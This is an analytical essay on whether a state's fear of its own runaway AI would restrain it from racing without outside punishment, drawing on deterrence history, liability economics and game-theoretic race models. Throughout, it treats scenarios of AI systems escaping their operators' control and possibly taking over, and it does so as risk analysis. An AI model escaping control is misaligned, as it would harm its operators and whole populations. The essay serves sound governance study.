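# Would Fear of Harm from Its Own Runaway AI Restrain a State Without Outside Punishment?

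## What self-deterrence is and when it would make punishment redundant

Self-deterrence is restraint that comes from the harm an act would do to the actor itself, without anyone else imposing a penalty. For example, a commander might leave his gas shells unused because the wind is blowing towards his own trenches. The idea applies to the debate over advanced artificial intelligence because some researchers expect AI systems to become hard to control. If a system escaped control, it could harm the networks, economy and population of the government that built it.

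Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. Blowback is harm to a state from its own weapon or system. An international red line is something states agree no AI system may do, and a crossing occurs when an AI system does it, whether or not any government chose it. External punishment is a penalty that other states impose after a crossing, such as sanctions, reparations or force.

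The strongest form of the claim is that outside punishment is redundant. A state whose AI escaped would be among the first to suffer and could lose everything, and governments know this, so they already have as much reason for caution as a threat could give them. If that is right, a red-line treaty needs no penalty clause. At most it needs assurance, meaning evidence that convinces each side that the other is holding back.

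Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues come close to this position in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. They assume that an uncontrolled superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at virtually all economically relevant tasks, would harm both its developer and the rival, and that this harm could exceed anything the winner of a race could gain. Their model has two rival states and no sanctions, and pausing is in each state's own interest once the states perceive the harm as great enough.

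In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also hold that one state's loss of control would threaten the survival of others, but they conclude that rivals will disable threatening projects. Rivals would be using outside force before any line is crossed, which presupposes that the builder's own fear will not be enough to restrain it.

Biological weapons are the usual model for the claim. Biberman writes in *Deterrence in the Age of Weaponizable Biotechnology* that experts long thought these weapons more likely to harm their users than their targets.

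### Where strategists took the idea from

Michaels (2024), in *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence*, traces the term to the late 1970s and early 1980s. One worry at the time was that fear of blowback would keep NATO from using nuclear weapons against a Warsaw Pact invasion, because they would explode on its own members' soil, above all in West Germany. Later writers broadened the term. Robert Jervis applied it to states that scare themselves with imaginary threats, citing Britain in the 1930s, which greatly exaggerated what German bombers could do and moderated its policy as a result. Richard Ned Lebow included the domestic political, moral and psychological harms that leaders anticipate, and T. V. Paul focused on reputation.

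Michaels defines self-deterrence more broadly, as any restraint that comes from fear of consequences other than those the adversary threatens. His definition includes President Kennedy's fear, in October 1962, that the Soviet Union would respond to an attack on Cuba by seizing West Berlin, which Moscow had not threatened to do. Kennedy's fear does not count under the narrower definition given above, because Soviet troops would have had to inflict the loss. The narrower definition is the useful one for runaway AI, because the dispute is about whether anyone else needs to act to restrain the state.

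As in the older debate, self-deterrence depends on what a government believes about the danger. British ministers held back because they overestimated a danger, and a government could also go ahead because it underestimated one. Roussel and colleagues concede that states decide based on the cost they perceive, not the actual cost.

Restraint alone is weak evidence of self-deterrence. Germany used no gas against Poland in 1939 or against Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands in 1940, although these countries were very unlikely to retaliate with gas, and Churchill publicly threatened retaliation only in May 1942. Michaels finds self-deterrence, in his broad sense, at least as plausible as any other explanation. But he also suggests that gas may have offered no military advantage, and that Hitler and his generals may have had bad memories of it from the First World War. A government with nothing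 to gain from an act will also refrain from it, so attributing restraint to fear of blowback requires showing that the government was tempted to act.

### Deterring something that nobody ordered

Gas and atomic bombs are used when somebody gives the order, whereas AI runs away without one. Governments let only their most senior leaders give that order, so a threat could be aimed at a specific person facing a specific choice. Some crossings will also be ordered, for instance when a government directs an AI system to carry out a forbidden attack, and ordinary deterrence applies to them.

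When a state loses control of an AI system, the system is doing something its operators did not intend and cannot promptly stop. A threat made at that point cannot work because nobody could comply with it. Fear of blowback and fear of punishment can therefore influence only earlier choices about whether to build the system, how fast, and with how much care.

Accident law has long dealt with harms that nobody chooses, such as factory explosions. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the legal economist Steven Shavell separates the decision to engage in a risky activity from the level of care taken while doing so. He builds his model around the level of care and then extends it to the decision to engage. For AI, the speed of development links the two. A state in a hurry takes less care, because building without regard for safety is faster and easier than building safely, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum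 and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

Decision-makers therefore give less weight to any harm that would come only after the accident, because they multiply it, explicitly or by instinct, by how likely they think the accident is.

### A rule of thumb and three cases

A simple rule makes this exact. It is a deliberate simplification, close in form to one that Shavell gives for a person or firm whose assets are smaller than the harm it might cause, and its numbers are illustrations and not estimates. Let

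- B be the extra gain that a government expects from the risky course, compared with a safer one;
- p be the perceived risk, meaning the probability of loss of control that decision-makers believe in, which may differ from the true one;
- H be the total harm that loss of control would do worldwide;
- s be the own share of the harm, meaning the part of H that the state taking the risk, and those who decide for it, would bear.

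A government that weighs losses in proportion to their probability takes the risky course when

B > p × s × H.

Now suppose that loss of control always leads to a crossing, and that other states would then impose a punishment F with probability a. The condition becomes

B > p × (sH + aF).

Set B at 10 and H at 400, and let the punishment be certain (a = 1) and worth 100.

| Case | Perceived risk (p) | Own share (s) | Expected cost without punishment | Expected cost with punishment | What the state does |
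|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk believed, harm at home | 0.10 | 0.5 | 20 | 30 | Holds back either way |
| Risk misjudged | 0.02 | 0.5 | 4 | 6 | Proceeds either way |
| Harm elsewhere | 0.10 | 0.1 | 4 | 14 | Holds back only under threat |

In the top row the claim is correct. The state expects to lose 20 to gain 10, so it would stop even without the threat of punishment. In the middle row the danger is the same, but the government estimates it at a fifth of its true size. The harm it expects to suffer drops to 4, and even a punishment that everyone knows is certain raises its expected loss only to 6, which is too little to stop it. In the bottom row the government judges the risk correctly but expects nine-tenths of the damage to fall on other people. It again expects to suffer harm of 4, but the same punishment raises its expected loss to 14, so it stops.

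So punishment after the fact makes up for weak self-deterrence far better when a state expects the harm to fall elsewhere than when it misjudges the risk. A government that does not expect an accident does not expect to be punished for one either. To stop a state, the threat of punishment, aF, must exceed B/p − sH. That threshold is 60 for the state that expects the harm to fall elsewhere, and would be only a little over 100 even if the state bore none of the harm. For the state that misjudges the risk, it is 300. If that government put the risk at half a per cent instead of two, the threshold would be 1,800, and it grows without limit as the government's estimate of the risk approaches zero.

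Even in the top row, the state restrains itself only as long as it puts the risk above 5 per cent. With the threat in place, that threshold falls to about 3.3 per cent, so the threat would still restrain a state that modestly underestimated the risk, but not one that grossly underestimated it. Costlow (2024), in *Tailoring Deterrence by Studying Restraints at the Nuclear Brink*, argues similarly that, with nuclear weapons, understanding a state's own reasons for restraint can help others design threats that reinforce them. On that view the two kinds of deterrence work together, and a threat that adds a safety margin is not entirely redundant.

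The same calculation applies to safety measures. Suppose all three states build their systems anyway, and a safety measure costs 1 and removes a tenth of the risk. The measure is worth 2 to the first state, which adopts it without any threat of punishment. It is worth only 0.4 to each of the others, so they skip it. The threat of punishment raises its value to 1.4 for the state that expects the harm to fall elsewhere, and that state now adopts it. For the state that disbelieves the risk, the value rises only to 0.6, so that state still skips it.

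Other states can get around disbelief by changing what they punish. Shavell compares strict liability, where an injurer pays for any accident, with a negligence rule, where an injurer who took proper care pays nothing. Negligence gives a stronger incentive to take care because care removes the liability entirely instead of making it slightly less likely. If other states punished only those crossings that followed a failure to adopt the safety measure, even the disbelieving state would adopt it, because doing so would cut its expected cost from 6 to 4.6, including the cost of the measure. A penalty on the risky step itself, imposed whether or not anything goes wrong, is stronger still. Any such penalty above 6 would stop the disbelieving state, whereas a penalty imposed only after an accident would need to be 300. Both approaches require other states to see what a government is doing inside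 its AI programme before a disaster, which punishing a visible crossing does not.

### When the accident already takes everything

The rule so far assumes that a punishment always adds to the loss, but Shavell's article is about the situation in which it cannot. He calls a party judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it has caused. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, because either would take everything they have. An electric utility worth $100 million may therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, and then spend too little on its safety.

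There is also a limit to how much a state can lose. Suppose that everything the government in the example cares about is worth 200. In the top row of the table, loss of control already destroys all 200, so the threat adds nothing, but none is needed. The limit matters more in the middle row, where the expected cost stays at 4 instead of rising to 6, and no threat of later punishment, however large, can change it. The punishment counts in full only in the bottom row, where the accident destroys 40 and leaves the state with 160, so outside threats have leverage over governments that expect to survive their own accident.

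A state harmed by its own AI differs from Shavell's injurer, who harms others and loses only what a court takes from him, so poverty makes him careless. The state suffers the harm directly, so having nothing left for others to take gives it no reason to be reckless. But its losses are still capped, as the injurer's are, which limits the effect of ever graver warnings. If a government counts only its own losses, an accident that destroys every country is no worse for it than one that destroys only its own. In the example, raising the total harm from 400 to 4,000 while the state's own loss stays at 200 lowers its share from 0.5 to 0.05, so the product of share and total harm remains 200. The greater harm gives the government no additional self-interested reason for restraint, though concern for the rest of humanity might restrain it.

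A catastrophe on that scale also makes punishment less likely, because the states that threatened it would be among the victims.

Shavell's remedies mostly avoid relying on a penalty that the injurer could not pay. He considers compulsory liability insurance, a minimum level of assets, liability for parties connected to the injurer, direct safety regulation and criminal sanctions. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, returns to the first two as conditions for taking part in a dangerous activity. No authority exists to set such conditions between sovereign states, and Rendall and colleagues note how hard it is to regulate a race to the bottom across borders.

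### The country's loss and the leaders' loss

"The state" is shorthand for a few people, whose losses may differ from those of the population. This difference is central to Jackson and Morelli's explanation of war. *Political Bias and War* (2007) defines a leader's political bias by comparing his ratio of risk to reward with that of the country at large. If there is no bias and treaties are enforceable, some payment from one country to the other can always avert a war, but if the bias is strong enough, sometimes no payment can. *The Political Economy of Warfare* describes a related mechanism in which incumbents who have an advantage in fighting wars may start them against their country's interests.

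This changes the result in the top row of the table, where the claim seemed safe. If the leaders enjoy the whole gain of 10 but feel only a quarter of the national loss, their expected cost falls from 20 to 5, and they go ahead. Sanctions do little to help because they too fall mainly on the population. With sanctions, the leaders' expected cost is 7.5 instead of 30, still below their gain of 10. A penalty on the leaders personally would need to be only a little over 50 to deter them. Shavell makes a similar point about criminal liability, since prison can deter people whom the loss of their assets would not.

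The gap between the harm to leaders and the harm to citizens depends on the accident. Bunkers would not save leaders from human extinction, but when hospitals, banks or power supplies fail, officials have protection that most citizens lack. Leaders can also have more to lose than citizens, as when an accident that the country would easily survive would cost a minister his career. Roussel and colleagues treat each nation as a single rational actor. They list this among the limits of their model and observe that a party facing a four-year election cycle may favour short-term decisions that contradict the nation's long-term interest.

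### How the claim can fail

The claim fails if governments misjudge the risk. Rendall and colleagues think this likely, because policymakers with no concrete evidence or experience of superintelligence tend to dismiss it as science fiction. Being right on average would not be enough either, because when several actors judge the same danger separately, the least cautious may determine the outcome for all (the unilateralist's curse). Self-deterrence therefore has to restrain the most optimistic government capable of building superintelligence, which is also the one that later punishment is least likely to deter.

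Self-deterrence also fails if the harm falls outside the state, or if its leaders expect it to. Roussel and colleagues rule this out by assuming that loss of control harms everyone. That assumption is reasonable for an AI that ends civilisation, but much less so for one that escapes its developer and does its damage on foreign networks, which is where the case for external punishment is strongest.

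Finally, a government may understand the danger, expect to suffer from it and still go ahead because of the winner's advantage (B), which is how much better it is to develop a decisive AI first than to see a rival do so. If B rises from 10 to 40, the state in the top row accepts an expected loss of 20, or of 30 with the punishment. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. A government that regards defeat as no better than ruin will compare only the probabilities of the two. It will race if it sees a 20 per cent chance of losing control and otherwise certain victory from racing, but a 50 per cent chance of defeat from holding back. The threat of later sanctions will not stop it, because the accident would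 leave nothing to sanction.

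## Game-theoretic models of states that fear their own AI

How much a government gains by racing depends partly on whether its rival races too. Racing may bring an outright win if the rival holds back, and holding back may bring defeat if the rival races. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices like these, where each side's best option depends on what the other does.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) is an early and influential model of an AI race in which fear of a disaster that would hit everyone does not keep the competitors careful. Roussel and colleagues credit it with first formalising this race to the bottom. Precautions slow a competitor down, so competition pushes each of them to skimp on safety, which raises the chance of disaster. The chance rises further if they know too much about each other's progress. But the model assumes that an uncontrolled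 AI can be no worse for a competitor than complete subjection to a rival, which matters a great deal for self-deterrence. Later authors dropped that assumption, and several of them concluded that fear of one's own AI could restrain a race.

### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

People who think a race is inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both do better if both hold back than if both race. The main alternative is the stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and to race if it does not. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each could catch a rabbit alone.

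The same rivalry can take either form, depending on how dangerous the race is. Suppose two equally capable states each value victory with a controllable AI at 10, defeat at −10, and the ruin of both states by an escaped AI at −90. If neither builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it wins unless it loses control of its AI. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and the first to finish wins unless it loses control. These numbers are illustrative, like those in the previous section. In each cell below, this state's expected payoff comes first and its rival's second.

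With a 5 per cent risk of losing control, the game is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| This state races | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

With a 20 per cent risk, it is a stag hunt:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| This state races | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

At 5 per cent, racing against a restrained rival brings 5 instead of 0, and racing against a racing rival brings −4.5 instead of −14. Both states therefore race and end up with −4.5, although each would get 0 if both held back. At 20 per cent, a state that races alone expects to lose 10, so neither wants to start while the other holds back. But if the rival races, racing brings −18 and holding back brings −26. Joint restraint and a joint race are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither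 state can do better by changing course alone.

The boundary between the two games is easy to find. Let V be the value of victory, D the value of doom and p the perceived risk. Racing alone is worth (1 − p)V − p|D|, which is negative once

p > V / (V + |D|).

The crossover probability of doom is 10 per cent if doom is 9 times as bad as winning is good, as in the tables, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. A government can therefore think doom quite unlikely and still prefer restraint if its rival also holds back. The formula does not include the value of defeat, so fear of losing gives a state no reason to race against a rival it knows is holding back.

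The crossover depends on how much leaders value victory. A leader who expected superintelligence to abolish ageing might see winning as the difference between dying and living indefinitely. Someone who hoped to shape the distant future could value victory as much as they dreaded doom, which would raise the crossover to 50 per cent. Such hopes are probably more common among the heads of AI companies than among ministers.

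### Needing punishment and needing assurance

Below the crossover, a treaty needs penalties, because each state would gain by cheating even if it knew the other was complying. In the 5 per cent table, a penalty of more than 5 for racing would remove the temptation to race alone and turn the game into a stag hunt. A penalty of more than 9.5 would make restraint the better choice even against a rival that races.

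Above the crossover, a treaty in principle needs no enforcement, because neither state wants to break it while the other keeps it. Each state still needs assurance that the other is complying, which in practice means some way to verify it. This result is the best formal support for the view that punishment is redundant.

It is weaker than it sounds, because the assurance has to be very good when the perceived risk is only a little above the crossover. At 20 per cent, holding back saves a state 10 if its rival also holds back and costs it 8 if the rival races. It should therefore hold back if it is more than 44 per cent confident in its rival's restraint. The same calculation for other levels of risk gives:

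| Perceived risk of losing control | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed for holding back |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 100 per cent |
| 12 per cent | 81 per cent |
| 15 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 44 per cent |
| 50 per cent | 11 per cent |

Penalties for racing can partly make up for a state's lack of confidence that its rival will hold back. If a state puts the risk at 12 per cent and expects racing to bring a penalty worth 4, it needs only 44 per cent confidence instead of 81. Outside punishment therefore helps even states that fear their own AI enough to prefer joint restraint, as long as they cannot be sure of each other. They still need verification, because a race has to be detected before anyone can punish it. Once inspectors can reliably confirm that neither side is racing, states above the crossover have little need for the penalty.

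### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) arrive at the stag hunt by accepting the assumptions behind the usual argument for racing. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to undermine even a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states are well informed, act rationally and put their own survival first. There would be no urgent reason to race without these assumptions, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also imply that a race endangers the state that runs it.

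The advantage must come suddenly to be decisive, because rivals could otherwise keep pace or intervene in time. But an AI that can overwhelm the great powers' armed forces can also overwhelm its owner's if it escapes. Sudden progress leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and competition draws resources away from that work. So the assumption that AI would give a sudden, decisive advantage makes the race worth entering, but it also makes losing control more likely and more harmful. The argument does not include an estimate of how likely loss of control is in absolute terms.

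They add two other dangers. Rivals that learn of the project may attack its data centres or chip factories before it is finished, and they have more reason to attack if the state prevents them from stealing its research. Even a superintelligence that stays under control would give the few people who command it enormous power at home and make a coup far easier, so a democracy that won the race could stop being a democracy.

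Of these three dangers, only loss of control is a clear case of self-deterrence. War is a harm that other states inflict. The concentration of power comes from the project itself, but it harms citizens more than the people in charge, some of whom might welcome it. The case for restraint in *The Manhattan Trap* therefore rests on more than fear of runaway AI.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with a payoff of 10 for each state from joint restraint and 1 from a joint race. For their argument to hold, a state that races alone must get 2 and the other state 0, but their table shows this only if the column player's payoff is listed first. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11 per cent confident that its rival will too. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. However, their payoffs put the two states far past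 the crossover, in the region where they need the least assurance.

They are almost as relaxed about enforcement. If both states are rational and know it, neither has a reason to cheat, and the prospect of war over a forbidden project "may be enforcement enough". But the prospect of war is an outside threat, even if no treaty spells it out. They also doubt that states could promise each other penalties large enough to matter when survival is at stake, so they prefer verification, which changes what each side knows but not the payoffs.

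Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring good enough to reassure a rival may also reveal secrets the rival can exploit. Controls on AI in general would face this problem in full because military and civilian systems look alike and both are widely used. A superintelligence project should be easier to monitor because it would need exceptionally large data centres, which satellites can see. Katzke and Futerman concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to build such systems with much less computing power.

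### Racing against one's own interest

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, make a related case about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They start from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and revise its payoffs in three steps. The payoffs show only how a state ranks the outcomes, so their size means little.

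| Stage of the argument | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Resulting game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A joint race is more dangerous than its advocates think | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Racing no longer always better |
| Cooperation and deterrence reduce the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

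Their reasons for the first revision include the risks of an AI takeover, a preventive war, misuse by whoever controls the AI, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Faster development makes these risks worse. If development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of ability before more capable ones replace them. Many precautions are also political, and legislation and treaties cannot keep pace with machine-learning research.

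The second revision concerns the prize, since being one step ahead may not be enough to dominate a rival. A bigger lead is hard to keep when rivals can steal the trained model or attack the data centre. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, might create a large lead, but it would also make the leading state more likely to lose control of its AI and so fail to dominate anyone.

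The table shows that fear of catastrophe does little by itself. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma after the first revision, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff only for a joint race, and the lone racer still gets 4. A danger that arises only when both states race cannot restrain a state that expects to race alone. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had also counted the danger to the lone racer, the game might have changed at that point, as it does in the example above when the risk rises from 5 to 20 per cent. In their sequence, the game becomes a stag hunt only when they add the benefits of cooperation and deterrence, which depend on what other states do.

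Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless. They consider such certainty unrealistic, since a state's own restraint makes its rival less likely to race. Katzke and Futerman agree with them that the game is a stag hunt but expect little need for enforcement, whereas Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong and perhaps react to quite small violations. The latter mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point and note that few concrete proposals exist.

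### How much fear is enough

The model in the 2026 preprint by Roussel and colleagues is more useful for testing self-deterrence, because it calculates how great the fear would have to be. Two states each choose once between racing and pausing. The model has these variables, with some letters changed here to avoid a clash with the previous section:

- Δ is the capability gap, meaning the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth.
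- W is the winner's advantage. It runs from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the winner takes everything.
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence to each state, measured against a safe win, which counts as 1. It can exceed 1.
- σ is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. The larger it is, the less a given lead or burst of speed improves a state's chances.
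- S is the level of safety. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which leaves a racing winner with a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). If only one of them races, its odds of winning rise by a factor of e^b, where b = (1 − S)/σ. The expected payoff of state i against state j is then

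P(i wins) × [Sᵢ − (1 − Sᵢ)C] + P(i loses) × [Sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − Sⱼ)C].

The first bracket covers the case where the state wins, and its victory is either safe or catastrophic. The second covers defeat, where the state keeps whatever the winner's advantage leaves it, unless the winner's AI escapes and ruins both. The danger a state faces therefore depends on how careful the winner was, whether the winner is that state or its rival.

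Comparing the payoffs gives two thresholds. Let R be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. A state prefers to pause beside a pausing rival if

C ≥ [W / (1 − S)] × (1 − e^(−b)) × R − 1,

and it prefers to pause beside a racing rival if

C ≥ [SW / (1 − S)] × (e^b − 1) × R − 1.

Depending on where the two states stand in relation to their thresholds, they find themselves in one of four strategic worlds:

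- In Safe Harmony, both fear catastrophe enough to pause.
- In Trust, each would pause beside a pausing rival and race beside a racing one. This is the stag hunt.
- In Preemption, both race because each fears being overtaken more than it fears catastrophe. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.

In this example, two equal rivals compete and the winner takes everything (W = 1). The figures below come from putting these values into the formulas; the preprint does not report them.

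| Uncertainty (σ) and rival's choice | Chance of a safe win: pause / race | Chance of catastrophe: pause / race | Cost above which pausing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, rival pauses | 50.0% / 57.7% | 0% / 10.2% | 0.76 |
| 0.2, rival races | 32.1% / 42.5% | 10.2% / 15.0% | 2.16 |
| 0.1, rival pauses | 50.0% / 69.5% | 0% / 12.3% | 1.59 |
| 0.1, rival races | 18.2% / 42.5% | 12.3% / 15.0% | 8.86 |

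With σ at 0.2, a state that races past a pausing rival raises its chance of a safe win by 7.7 percentage points but takes on a 10.2 per cent chance of catastrophe. Racing is a bad choice if the loss from catastrophe exceeds about three-quarters of the value of winning. Most people who believe that superintelligence could end civilisation would put the loss far higher.

If the rival is already racing, the same fear deters the state much less, because holding back prevents little of the harm. The state faces a 10.2 per cent chance of catastrophe even if it pauses, since the rival will probably win and may lose control of its AI. Joining the race adds only 4.8 percentage points to that danger and raises the state's own chance of a safe win by 10.4 points. Pausing therefore makes sense only if the harm from catastrophe is more than twice the value of the prize. With σ at 0.1, speed matters more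 and joining adds only 2.7 points of danger, so the harm has to be almost nine times the value of the prize.

Unequal rivals respond to the same danger differently. Suppose that σ is 0.2 and the frontrunner would win four times out of five if both sides made the same choice. The frontrunner then pauses, whatever the laggard does, once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds 0.27 times the value of the prize. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard keeps racing until the harm exceeds 1.81 times the value of the prize, because racing raises its chance of finishing first from 20 to 35 per cent. The range between those two thresholds is called Subversion. In it, the frontrunner holds back for fear of its own technology while the laggard races, even though a catastrophe would harm both equally.

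A smaller prize makes restraint much easier. With equal rivals and σ at 0.2, halving the winner's advantage to 0.5 lowers the threshold for pausing when the rival races from 2.16 to 0.58. If the rival pauses, a state prefers to pause too, however little harm it thinks a catastrophe would do. Agreements to share the benefits of advanced AI would therefore weaken the temptation to race without threatening anyone.

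### When holding back cannot reduce the danger

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) present a model with fewer variables in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. Each country's payoff falls by c if either of them accelerates.

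Let G be the difference between the payoffs of finishing first and second, and let x be a country's chance of finishing first if only the other country accelerates. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x) × G. If that gain exceeds the cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a stag hunt, a kind of coordination game. For example, if G is 100 and x is 30 per cent, the gain is 20, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 20 and a stag hunt if it is above 20.

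The RAND model agrees with the other models about a rival that holds back, but it differs sharply from the model of Roussel and colleagues about a rival that races. In the RAND model, the harm follows as soon as anyone accelerates, even if the careful country finishes first. Once the rival has accelerated, holding back does not lower the danger, and a country always does better by accelerating too, however large c is. Safe Harmony therefore cannot arise. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, the danger depends on the winner's care, so a cautious state can still reduce it by winning. Which model is more realistic depends on whether a careful winner could prevent or contain a reckless loser's AI, and neither model can settle that.

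Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance that AGI arrives in each round. Until it does, each country earns interim returns from the AI it already has. If those returns favour caution, it can last even where the one-off game would be a prisoner's dilemma. In the example, suppose that c is 11, which makes the net gain from accelerating alone 9. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, caution survives as long as it earns at least 1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 9 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. It may fail well before then, since a country that accelerates could well earn more from the start.

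In another version, each country threatens to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. This threat sustains cautious development if the countries are patient enough and the interim returns are favourable. It is a threat of punishment, although the rival carries it out simply by joining the race. Abraham and colleagues point out that it works only if countries can detect each other's cheating.

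### What the models take for granted

All of these models leave out the circumstances in which the previous section found self-deterrence weakest. Abraham and colleagues, like Roussel and colleagues, assume that both sides suffer the harm, and mention only as a possible extension that one country might push more of the risk onto others. Katzke and Futerman have more reason to assume a common danger, because they discuss an AI that could defeat every army in the world. If a state in the stag hunt that opened this section expected most of the harm to fall elsewhere, and so lost 10 from doom instead of 90, it would not prefer to match a rival's restraint until the risk reached 50 per cent.

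The models also assume that the two sides see the same danger. Abraham and colleagues state this assumption and list differing perceptions as a subject for future work. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same cost and the same 15 per cent risk, which they base on surveys of AI researchers. Their threshold is very sensitive to that risk figure. If a government believed that racing brought the same gain in speed but only a 5 per cent risk, the cost needed for it to pause when its rival also pauses would rise from 0.76 to about 4.3 times the prize (σ = 0.2).

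One state's optimism about the risk is enough to make both states race. Suppose that one state puts the risk at 20 per cent and its rival puts it at 5 per cent. On the rival's estimate, it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races. The worried state knows this and expects a payoff of −26 from holding back and −18 from racing, so it races too, even though its estimate of the danger is correct. More openness about the two programmes would not help, because it could only confirm that the rival intends to race. Here a treaty needs either evidence that changes the rival's mind about the risk or a penalty on racing, which in this example would have to reduce the rival's payoff by more than 5.

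A less obvious assumption in both models is that careful development always succeeds safely. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, when both states pause, one of them still goes on to win, with no risk of catastrophe. In the RAND model, two countries that keep to the baseline pace get AGI without the harm that racing can cause. If care only lowered the risk, restraint would be worth less than these models suggest. If a pause meant that nobody built superintelligence, both states would avoid the danger but also lose the benefits.

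### Accepting the risk with open eyes

Katzke and Futerman give an example of a government that knowingly takes the risk. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and believes there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It goes ahead because it considers a Chinese superintelligence, whether or not China keeps control of it, no better than losing control of its own.

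The threat of later punishment would add almost nothing here, but assurance could reverse the decision. If inspections convinced Washington that the chance of a Chinese project was below 10 per cent, the same fears would lead it to hold back. This is the best case for assurance over punishment, and it concerns a government whose fear of its own AI is not enough to restrain it.

The slogan "Better dead than Red" expresses the same ranking of defeat and destruction. In the stag hunt with the risk at 20 per cent, a state that values both defeat and doom at −90 still doesn't want to race if its rival holds back. But if its rival races, holding back now leaves it 40 points worse off than racing too, instead of 8. It therefore needs to be 80 per cent confident that its rival will hold back, up from 44 per cent. The crossover stays where it was, but restraint becomes much harder to reach.

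*Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts a double-digit tolerance for risk with the decision to go ahead with the first atomic bomb test in 1945. Manhattan Project scientists had feared that the test might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable probability at three in a million, and the test went ahead because calculations put the risk lower. By the crossover formula, a state that draws the line at 10 per cent treats doom as 9 times as bad as victory is good, while Compton's line implies a ratio of more than 300,000. Nazi Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test, so there was no imminent German bomb to weigh against caution. But Katzke and Futerman quote Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending mankind, which suggests that a rival would have made no difference to him. The models cannot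 predict whether a government will take this view or the opposite one, "Better dead than Red".

The danger also grows with the number of states that accept the risk. If three powers each run an independent 10 per cent risk of losing control, the chance that at least one of them does is about 27 per cent. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this to global Russian roulette.

Some economists leave rivals out and ask how much risk would be worth taking for economic growth. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) asks when society should continue the rapid progress of AI and when it should stop. Much depends on how quickly additional income loses its value. As a simplified illustration, not taken from Jones, suppose that being alive at today's standard of living is worth 6 units and that every tenfold rise in income adds another 2.3. A person with these values would accept up to a 28 per cent risk of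 extinction for a tenfold rise in income and up to 43 per cent for a hundredfold rise. If no amount of income could add more than 1 unit, the limit would be 14 per cent. Someone who is already comfortable and would gain little from more income should therefore be much more cautious.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that, in several scenarios, a benevolent planner would sacrifice at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to remove even small risks of extinction. The planner counts everyone's losses and has no rival, so a government that counts only its own country's losses and also fears defeat has two reasons to accept more risk.

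### Sabotage in place of self-restraint

*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary moratorium as unworkable. Militaries want the abilities that make advanced AI dangerous, such as hacking, and the paper argues that states will break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. In the terms used above, it predicts that powerful states will behave as if they were below the crossover.

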